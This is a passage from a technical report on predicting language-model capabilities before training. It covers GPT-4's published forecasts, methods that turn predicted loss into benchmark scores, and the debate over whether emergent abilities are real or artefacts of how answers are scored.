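The charts also show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. OpenAI withheld the actual amount, along with the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders can see that the forecast extrapolated across a factor of 1,000 or 10,000 in compute, but they can't compare the curve with other developers' curves or use it to predict a different model. OpenAI had much better information than anyone outside. *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, by an outsider who had published predictions for the model, concluded that OpenAI's predictions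 were probably more accurate.

GPT-4 was probably also easier to forecast than its successors. Its exam results came mostly from pretraining, so small pretraining runs gave evidence about most of the finished model's ability on such tests. This is less true of models that gain much of their skill from later reinforcement learning.

### What OpenAI and others have published since

In the technical report, OpenAI said it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published another forecast like the one for GPT-4 since.

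GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, would have been an obvious candidate for a published forecast. OpenAI (2025) called it the company's largest language model in its system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout training and again on the finished model. The card compares the results with those of earlier models but gives no predicted scores. GPT-4.5 did worse on most of these tests than o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* concluded that the increase in size had brought no clear jump in measured capabilities. A registered forecast would have shown whether OpenAI expected this or had hoped for better results.

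OpenAI probably still predicts loss internally. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an April 2025 discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes them as saying they still considered the internal codebase their best test material. They described the loss as predictable but called the improvements in intelligence that come with lower loss "mysterious".

Deciding what to forecast is a further problem with later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a system made of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them for each request. A forecaster would have to specify which of these the forecast covered, or predict how the router would behave. The account of training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and reinforcement learning in three short paragraphs and has no forecast.

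Other developers have published little of this kind. Meta came closest in 2024, when it compared predicted and actual results on a multiple-choice science test for its largest Llama 3 model. This comparison is a useful check of the method, but the test didn't measure dangerous ability.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI also set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had met it by the company's own metrics. The goal was more specific than most public statements about what future models will do, because it had a date and a definition. But it didn't predict what a particular training run would produce, and a developer can change its plans to reach a goal.

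OpenAI's expectations about hacking came closer to a forecast. In December 2025 it said that its models' scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. It expected upcoming models to continue this trend, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), and was planning as though each one could reach "High", the second-highest level in its safety framework. This was a sensible basis for planning and right about the direction, but it couldn't be checked precisely because OpenAI named no model and gave no future score.

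Eight months later OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the highest level, "Critical", for Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The announcement mentions no forecast, though OpenAI may have had a private one. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

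## Turning predicted loss into predicted benchmark scores

A developer that can predict its next model's loss still has to work out how the model will score on benchmarks. It can predict the loss and then convert it into a score, or it can fit one curve directly from compute to score. Both methods have predicted scores to within a few percentage points on well-known benchmarks, mostly ones where smaller models were already making progress. Neither is reliable for an arbitrary task, and a small error in predicted loss can become a large error in predicted score.

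### Two-step prediction

Meta used the two-step method to predict how its largest Llama 3 model would score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model had 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta first trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using at most 10²² operations each. It measured their loss on the correct answers alone, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the text of those answers. It then fitted a straight line relating this loss to compute and extended the line to the large model's compute.

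In the second step, Meta fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, relating that loss to accuracy. The curve flattens at both ends because weak models score near chance and no model can score above 100%. The small models covered only part of the curve, so Meta added its older Llama 2 models, some of which had been trained with more compute. This shortened the second extrapolation, but Meta had to assume that both generations followed the same curve, even though the Llama 2 models had different training data and a different tokenizer.

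Meta reports that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the large model's final score, which is impressive because the largest trial run used about 1/3,800 of that model's compute. However, Meta published no dated prediction. It also showed the result for only one benchmark, so outsiders can't tell whether the method worked as well on others.

Bhagia and colleagues used a similar method for their eight tests. They used Hoffmann's formula to predict the loss on the correct answers from model size and amount of data, then fitted an S-curve to about 1,400 measurements from finished and partly trained small models. They also added an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, because without it the curve was sometimes wrong for tests that were too hard for the small models.

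### How a small error in loss grows

Suppose that accuracy on a test with four options per question follows this curve:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + exp(40(L − 1.85)))

L is the loss, 0.25 is the score from guessing, 1.85 is the loss at which a model scores halfway between guessing and perfect, and 40 sets the steepness. The numbers are illustrative. The table shows the effect of a 0.02 (about 1%) error in the predicted loss.

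| Actual loss | Actual score | Forecast if predicted loss is 0.02 too high | Forecast if predicted loss is 0.02 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | 26% | 26% | 28% |
| 1.85 | 63% | 48% | 77% |
| 1.75 | 99% | 97% | 99% |

An error of 1% is good for a loss forecast, but in the middle of this curve it moves the predicted score by about 15 percentage points. The two fits to Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments differed by about 4%, giving losses of 1.81 and 1.89 for the same large model, which this curve would turn into scores of 87% and 38%. At either end of the curve, the same errors barely change the predicted score, so a forecast can look very accurate just because the test was easy for the large model.

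Real curves can be much gentler. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Bhagia and colleagues' loss forecast for their 13-billion-parameter model was off by 18.5%, but their accuracy forecast was off by only 4.7%. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the loss forecast was within 1% and the accuracy forecast was off by 7.8%. Nearly all of that error must have come from the second step, so a better loss forecast would not have helped much.

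### Direct prediction

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that developers would do better to skip the loss. The team, at Apple, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they used this formula:

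−log(Q) = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. OpenAI used almost the same formula for GPT-4's programming ability, but averaged the logarithms of the pass rates on individual problems, while the Apple team took the logarithm of the overall score.

On multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing would score zero. With four options, 40% accuracy becomes a rescaled score, Q, of (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −log(Q), Q rises from 20% to 45%, then to 67% and 82%. The formula also gives an S-shaped curve, but without a separate forecast of loss.

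Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested it on models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. On average, the predictions were off by 2.0% of the actual score, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the difference to errors in the first step that the second step amplifies. In their separate results for the twelve benchmarks, the direct formula's average error was higher, at 4.7%, with errors of 9.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.4% on one of the two programming tests.

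Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, their average error was more than 30 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the two-step method. But they used a different direct formula, and their forecasting problem was harder because their target models used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest trial run, and far more text per parameter than any of the trial models. Krajewski and colleagues' comparison covered less than a factor of seven in compute, so it can't show which method would be better over the factor of several thousand that Meta attempted.

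Each method also suits different tests. Direct prediction works for programming problems and other tests with no fixed list of answers, where it is unclear which text a developer should measure the loss on. But it needs trial models that score above chance, and Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 percentage points above chance. The two-step method can use evidence from weaker models, because the loss on the right answers can keep falling while a model is still guessing. Fitting the S-curve still requires some models that have started to succeed.

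### Average scores and single tasks

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) compared forecasts of average scores with forecasts of scores on single tasks. The researchers collected results for 36 model sizes across 11 designs. They estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, then fitted S-curves relating loss to scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. They tested the method by fitting the curves to only the smaller models and checking the predictions against the larger models' scores.

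Epoch AI predicted overall benchmark scores with an average error of 6 percentage points for models trained with up to ten times as much compute as those in the fitted data. The error was below 10% for more than half of the individual tasks, but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks. Errors also grew as the gap in compute widened. A developer should be able to predict its own models' scores more accurately, because Epoch AI combined models with different designs.

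Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They examined how scores changed as loss fell on 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used to test their models. Scores rose smoothly enough to follow a simple formula on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, as loss fell, scores dropped, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend, or suddenly shot up.

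The researchers also found that the relationship between loss and benchmark scores depended on details of the experiment. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, models trained on two different collections of text followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on web text. When they measured loss on computer code instead, one collection appeared much better than the other. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one research group's models but improved steadily in those of another group, which had used a different model design and number of answer options.

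Krajewski and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the view that benchmark scores are unpredictable, but their test differed from that of Lourie and colleagues. They measured the errors of actual extrapolations, using popular benchmarks and leaving out results near chance. Lourie and colleagues sorted tasks by the shape of their curves, and counted a sudden rise as irregular even if an S-curve might have fitted it. They kept all 46 tasks, including those with no visible progress.

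The Apple team also controlled the training recipe closely. When they trained a second series of models on web text alone, without the added code and mathematics, scores on the code and mathematics tests fell to about chance. These models scored more than 10 points above chance on only eight of the twelve benchmarks.

Both conclusions are therefore reasonable for the cases they cover. A developer with a fixed training recipe can often forecast scores on a test where its trial models are clearly improving, but it can't assume that the next skill will be as predictable. The 39% figure is better evidence of that risk than an average error on twelve chosen benchmarks. However, it comes from one set of models and would probably change with better tuning or different tasks, so it isn't a general success rate.

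### The effect of wrong answers

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the wrong answers as well as the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks. They followed the calculation that turns a model's output into a score:

1. Find the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write.
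2. Convert the logarithm into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the answers on offer.
4. Mark the question correct if the right answer has the highest share.

One study measured how closely the result of each scoring step followed compute on every question. On ARC Challenge, the correlation between compute and the log probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Converting the log probability to a probability did not change this share, because it leaves the models in the same order. Dividing by the total probability of all the answer choices reduced the share to about 40%, and marking the answers right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks.

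Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to the right answer on a question with four options. It gets the question right if each wrong answer has 20%, but wrong if one of them has 50%. A forecast of the right answer's probability alone can't distinguish these cases.

A better model can even miss a question that a weaker one got right. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the most likely wrong answer 1 in 20,000. A larger model gives them 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500. The right answer has become ten times more likely, but the wrong one has become forty times more likely, so the larger model picks it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong answers often do become more likely together, though by widely varying amounts, probably because a plausible wrong answer resembles the right one.

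Averaging over many questions doesn't necessarily solve this. Random errors tend to cancel, but changes in the probabilities of wrong answers affect the score only when a wrong answer overtakes the right one or falls behind it. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong answer to every question, but they haven't shown that anyone can do this accurately.

Adding the wrong answers to the loss isn't enough either. Bhagia and colleagues tried an intermediate measure that included them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it cut the prediction error on OpenBookQA from 7.8% to 0.2% but raised it on MMLU from 0.7% to about 20%. They could tell which measure was better for each benchmark only after they had the large model's scores, too late for a forecast.

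Krajewski and colleagues' results show that a benchmark's overall score can rise smoothly even if performance on individual questions changes irregularly. This is useful to a developer, but it has to check for a smooth rise on each benchmark, because a smooth fall in loss does not guarantee one.

### Whether equal loss means equal skill

Two-step forecasts assume that models with the same loss will get similar scores. In their 2026 work on small models, Lourie and colleagues assume only that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities when their loss is equal, whatever their size, design or training settings. They base this on earlier experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in which it held even for models with different tokenizers.

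Hu and colleagues argue that an average loss can hide important differences. For example, a model with a loss of 1 on every token has the same average as a model with a loss of 0.5 on 90% of tokens and 5.5 on the other 10%. If that 10% are the steps of calculations, the second model will probably be much worse at mathematics.

To test whether this information matters, Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict benchmark scores from the probabilities a model gave to individual tokens and the model's scores from the first fifth of its training run. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for ordinary S-curves. The S-curves used the model's true later loss, so even a developer who forecast loss perfectly would have made those errors. The network had the advantage of early scores, but a version given those scores and only the average probabilities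 did worse.

Training data probably explains much of the disagreement, because Hu and colleagues tested their predictions across different data sets and model families. If a developer replaces some general text with mathematics, its next model might have the same average loss as an earlier one but be much better at mathematics.

Even if models with the same loss have the same skills, this is of limited help before training, because the large model should reach a lower loss than any trial run it could be compared with. Lourie and colleagues accept that capabilities are often impossible to predict in advance, even if all models with the same loss would share them.

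### Proxy measures

Researchers have responded by looking for measures that are more closely tied to a skill than average loss is but still show progress in weak models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* measures how well a model predicts each token in worked solutions by experts. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the next step when given the start of a good solution. The researchers combined ten measures, such as how highly the model ranked the expert's next token, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, giving 80 possible proxies.

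A combination of these proxies ranked 18 reasoning models much more accurately than loss did, with an average correlation of 0.81 instead of 0.36 on tests the researchers hadn't used to choose the combination. The researchers also used the proxies to compare training datasets. Using models with about one hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, they correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better billion-parameter model for more than 85% of pairs. A developer could make this comparison before its main run, but picking the better dataset is easier than predicting the final score.

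The proxies' forecasts of actual scores, which started partway through a training run, were the most accurate on average, but a simpler forecast from loss or compute did better on five of the ten tests. The researchers tested these forecasts on one 7-billion-parameter model and didn't include tasks in which a model acts as an agent. No single proxy was best on every test, so a developer also has to choose a proxy before it knows the result.

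*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) offers another way to predict scores on tests where small models score almost zero. Stanford researchers made each test easier by giving the models hints, information that the test would normally withhold. Accuracy rose smoothly as they gave more help, so they could use the easier versions to forecast performance on the original test.

This method used trial models of at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the GSM8K score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute, and was accurate to within 3 percentage points. The larger model scored 25.9%, while a standard formula fitted to the same trial models would have predicted about 13%. Adding trial models with up to 10²² operations improved the standard forecast by only one point. Hints reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3 across GSM8K and two much harder tests, AIME and HLE.

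This is probably the most promising of these methods for predicting dangerous skills, because it can find a trend while small models still fail without help. A typical error of 4.3 points is still large for a test on which the true score might be 5%. The method also requires useful hints, which may be much harder to write for a long hacking task than for a mathematics problem with a known solution.

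### When to trust a predicted score

A close fit to the trial runs doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. In the experiments with proxies, all three methods closely fitted the early HellaSwag results, but when the researchers extended the curves 18-fold, the forecast from loss was off by 9 percentage points and the one from the best proxy by 0.3. As with loss curves, predicting the largest trial runs from the smaller ones is a better check. This test should cover as large an increase in compute as the trial runs allow, because accuracy over a sevenfold increase is weak evidence of accuracy over a 1,000-fold increase.

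Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss on ten tests fluctuated over the last ten saved versions of one small model. Their forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model tended to be less accurate on tests with larger fluctuations (correlation 0.82). They had already left the two tests they considered noisier, BoolQ and Winogrande, out of their main results, so their average error of 4 points applies only to a selected group of tests.

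A trustworthy forecast should also include a range. If the predicted loss could be off by 0.02 in either direction, the curve in the earlier example gives a range of 48% to 77%, so quoting only 63% would be misleading. The range should also account for uncertainty about the S-curve. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that they report average errors without calibrated ranges. Hu and colleagues tested their ranges and found that those meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%, but these forecasts started partway through training.

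Curves can also go out of date. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimated the best scores that developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. Estimates from earlier models held up well for later releases on four of six tests, but the best mathematics scores kept rising. A developer that relies on older models for its S-curve, as Meta did, should check that its newest small models still fall on the curve.

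If every trial model fails at a skill, the fitted curve will usually predict a score near zero for the large model, whether or not that model will have the skill. A developer should treat that result as a failure to forecast, not as evidence that the model will be safe.

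## Telling a real jump from an effect of the scoring

A model sometimes succeeds at a task that every smaller model failed. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps reflect a sudden change in the model or result from how people score its answers. Scoring explains many of the published cases, but some jumps remain after researchers correct for it. The distinction matters less to a forecaster than it might seem, because an ability that grows smoothly can still be hard to predict and become useful suddenly.

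### How the dispute began

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) contrasted the smooth fall in loss with abrupt gains in particular skills. Its clearest example was three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%.

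Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a specific ability to predicting the weather on a given day, which is harder than predicting it for a whole season. Three-digit addition is a tiny part of what a model might write, so a model can get much better at it without any visible change in its overall loss. They also pointed out that people can measure only the skills they think to test. Fitting better curves doesn't solve this problem, and a developer may not know about an ability even after the model exists.

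The usual definition of an emergent ability, one that smaller models lack and larger models have, comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. On a chart, performance stays close to chance up to some size and then rises well above it. They collected dozens of cases, including these:

| Ability | First model to show it | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
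|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA (Google) | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

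The last case shows how a developer can misinterpret scores that don't improve with scale. GPT-3 did no better than chance at comparing word meanings, and OpenAI suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google later scored above chance with the same general type of model and about eight times as much compute.

Another developer can't use a list like this to predict when a skill will appear. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suspected that the reason was PaLM's better training data and design.

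### The case that scoring creates the jumps

Schaeffer, who later led the work on wrong answers in multiple-choice tests, proposed a simpler explanation with two colleagues at Stanford. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model's loss falls smoothly, its chance p of getting each token right rises smoothly too. But if a test gives credit only when all n tokens of the answer are right, then

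accuracy ≈ pⁿ

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% adds only 11 points to the score, while raising it from 80% to 95% adds almost 50. A model at 50% would probably score zero on a 100-question test, so it would seem to lack the ability completely. The formula assumes that mistakes on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but the formula still gave curves much like the published ones.

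"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first tested whether scoring can produce an apparent jump by looking at arithmetic in four sizes of GPT-3. When only exact answers counted, the models seemed to acquire two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition abruptly. The improvement became smooth when the same answers were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct them. Exact scoring on many more questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer, roughly as it would if each token had the same independent chance of being right.

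*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* found that more than 92% of the jumps other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench came from two of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules, exact matching of text and marking multiple-choice answers right or wrong. On its own, that is fairly weak evidence that the scoring caused the jumps, because two such common rules would account for most of the jumps even if the jumps were real. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules per task and about ten families of models, BIG-Bench also has nearly 90,000 combinations, so some would show a jump by chance.

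In a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's recorded answers to multiple-choice tasks on which its performance had seemed to jump. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

Finally, they created jumps on purpose in small image models. The models' average error in reconstructing pictures fell smoothly with size, but the number of pictures with an error below a fixed cutoff rose abruptly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving a model credit only if it recognised several in a row correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created all the jumps in language models.

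In their paper's limitations section, Schaeffer and colleagues describe only some of the previously claimed abilities as mirages and do not rule out real ones. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper's narrower claim has much better support.

### Jumps that remain under smooth scoring

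Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same text with the same design, and gave them twelve tests in English and Chinese. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K and their Chinese counterparts), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and only then began to rise. This threshold was about the same for models of different sizes.

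They then rescored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, with two smooth measures, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, and the turning point was still there. Before it, at losses above 2.2, the Brier score improved but got no better than 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model that confidently picks at random does worse, so it can improve just by becoming less confident, without knowing any answers. The same thing may have happened with LaMDA, in which case a smooth Brier curve would be poor evidence that its knowledge was growing smoothly.

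This result seems solid for multiple-choice exams, but Du and colleagues didn't report smooth measures for the mathematics tests. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their training text and tokenizer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites a case in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in emergent abilities. A developer therefore can't use a turning point from someone else's models to predict when its own will reach one.

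Chance can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of tiny models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

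As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Suppose the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 70% and 95%. A developer that trains one model at each size could easily see two failures and then two successes, and conclude that the skill appears at the third size. Another developer using the same recipe might get its first success at the second size.

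The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact scoring with a smooth measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. They also found a split in somewhat more realistic models. They reset the last layers of a 500-million-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family in 80 different ways, then continued training each version on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%. The difference was largely whether the model had learned to answer in the required format.

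In the same research, the training loss of 80 language models formed a single smooth cluster even though their test results split, so an accurate forecast of training loss would not have shown which models would succeed. This effect may be weaker in large models, since a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached at least about chance level after every reset with the same mixture. But it could still matter for a skill at the edge of what a frontier model can learn, because the developer trains that model only once and cannot see how another seed would have turned out.

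Researchers haven't settled the dispute. *Small-Scale Experiments*, the October 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues, cites Du's and Zhao's results as evidence that well-chosen measures make scores less irregular but don't remove the problem. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that the answer depends on the task and on how the model learns, which seems right.

### Why smooth progress can still be a surprise

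People in this debate often confuse whether an ability grows smoothly with whether anyone could have forecast it and whether its practical effects arrive suddenly. Even if the Stanford team is right that abilities grow smoothly on every task, the other two questions remain open.

Wei and colleagues measured models' loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps. The loss improved even while the scores stayed near chance, which supports the view that scoring hides gradual progress. But the loss curves alone weren't enough to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise. That would also have required knowing how loss on each task translates into success.

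A developer can avoid that conversion by measuring very low success rates directly. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* does this with PassUntil, a repeated-sampling method that allows up to about 100,000 attempts at each question. A model that needs 50,000 attempts to pass once scores 0.002% instead of zero.

These tiny rates often rose smoothly, but the forecasts varied in accuracy. The programming forecast described earlier was the best of four, and the one for guessing films from emoji was 19% too high.

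Progress outpaced the standard formula on five tasks, all from a set of eight that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never passed, so the researchers couldn't establish the shape of the curve. With only 20 questions per task and no model above 2.4 billion parameters, the exact curves are uncertain, but predicting too little progress is a worrying error in a safety forecast.

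One possible cause is that a model can have several methods of solving a task. The method that works best in small models may improve slowly as models grow, while another starts out much worse but improves quickly. In the invented example in the table below, −log(pass rate) for the slowly improving method starts at 7 and falls by 20% with each tenfold increase in model size. For the quickly improving method, it starts at 30 and falls by 60%.

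| Model size (smallest model = 1) | Pass rate with the slow method | Pass rate with the fast method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.0006% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 5.7% | 46% |

Suppose each model uses whichever method works better. A developer with trial models at the first three sizes would see pass rates of 0.09%, 0.4% and 1.1%. The standard formula would fit these perfectly and predict 2.8% and 5.7% for the two larger models, but the true rates would be 15% and 46%. Nothing jumps in this example, and measuring the trial models' pass rates more precisely wouldn't improve the prediction.

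The PassUntil paper found that a model of this kind fitted its results better than the standard formula. It also showed mathematically that performance on a task with many steps should not accelerate in this way. If success at each step follows the standard formula, the hardest step increasingly holds back the whole task, so progress slows relative to the formula. The many-step explanation can account for a sudden rise on an ordinary chart, but not for this extra acceleration.

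Practical effects can be sudden even when capability grows smoothly and the forecast is smooth too. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it completes the attack 12% of the time. At 95% it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Counting completed steps would give a smoother curve, but an attacker who gets through 19 steps may still gain nothing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that in many settings that matter for policy, the all-or-nothing measure may be the one people care about.

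A developer that had measured the success rate for each step could have predicted this rise, though it may still have surprised everyone else. Developers also train models at widely spaced sizes. GPT-3's addition score went from 8% to 80% between two versions, one 13 times the size of the other, and the chart alone can't show whether the score would have risen gradually at sizes in between. People who use only the released models experience a jump even if it would have.

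### How to check a jump

A developer can start by rescoring the answers it already has, counting wrong digits in arithmetic or completed steps in a long task. If this smoother measure improves steadily while the original score stays flat, scoring explains at least part of the jump. The developer should also compare the smoother measure with what a model could get by guessing. Otherwise it may mistake better-calibrated guessing for knowledge, as with the Brier scores above.

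The next check is to measure the small models more precisely, with more questions or more attempts at each question. A score of zero out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of 1% or 2%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model with a true rate of 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts. Repeated attempts, the method used in PassUntil, work well for programs and written answers but aren't suitable for multiple-choice tests, where random guessing can hide a small improvement.

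Testing more models between the largest one that fails and the smallest one that succeeds shows whether the rise is as steep as it looked. Training these models can be expensive, but developers can sometimes use saved versions from partway through a training run instead. Du and colleagues found that partly trained large models scored about the same as smaller models with the same loss. This holds only if the models share the same training data and design.

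The developer should also repeat some of the small runs with different seeds and report how many succeed, as well as the average score. An average of 40% could mean that every model gets 40% of questions right, or that four models in ten have learned the skill completely and the others not at all. The developer has to infer the large run's chances from these small runs, and the first case suggests it will get a moderate score, while the second suggests it will either succeed completely or fail completely.

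None of these checks helps much if the small models show no sign of the skill under any measure. Snell and colleagues tried to bring the skill out earlier by fine-tuning, which means training a finished or partly finished model further on examples of the task. They found that a fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher loss, and so at an earlier point in pretraining or a smaller size, than an ordinary one. More examples move this point further. They described the score with a flat line that turns upward at a corner:

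score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss and B is roughly the score from guessing. E is the loss at which the model starts to beat chance, and A sets how quickly its score rises afterwards. The corner moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D, according to

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on varying numbers of examples and fitted the two formulas together. They then extended the second formula down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave them the loss at which a model should acquire the skill without fine-tuning, and they checked the prediction against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

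The method worked on all four tests they tried, in the sense that it predicted the turning point to within 0.1 in loss. How far ahead it worked varied:

| Test | Compute at which the skill appeared, relative to the most heavily trained model needed for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

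Being within 0.1 is a fairly loose standard for success, although many predictions were much closer. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which Meta's Llama 2 models scored almost zero. They predicted that the skill would appear at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, which corresponds to roughly 325 billion parameters. If a difference of 0.15 represents a more than fourfold increase in size, an error of 0.1 could mean predicting that the skill will appear in a model of very much the wrong size. Nobody could check the APPS forecast, because Meta didn't train a larger Llama 2.

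Fine-tuning also requires suitable examples. Snell and colleagues suspect that it may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and they don't know whether it reveals an ability the model already has or speeds up the learning of a new one. Still, it provides evidence when models score only zero on an ordinary test, and a developer can use its previous frontier model as the smaller model.

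The main limitation is how far ahead the predictions reach, measured in training compute. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's programming results from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, but only for problems that the small models could sometimes solve. For skills that small models lack completely, Snell and colleagues made predictions for models with two to four times as much compute. If a developer's next model uses ten times as much compute as its last, a dangerous skill could appear well beyond the range in which this method has worked.

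## Allowing for post-training, reasoning time and tools

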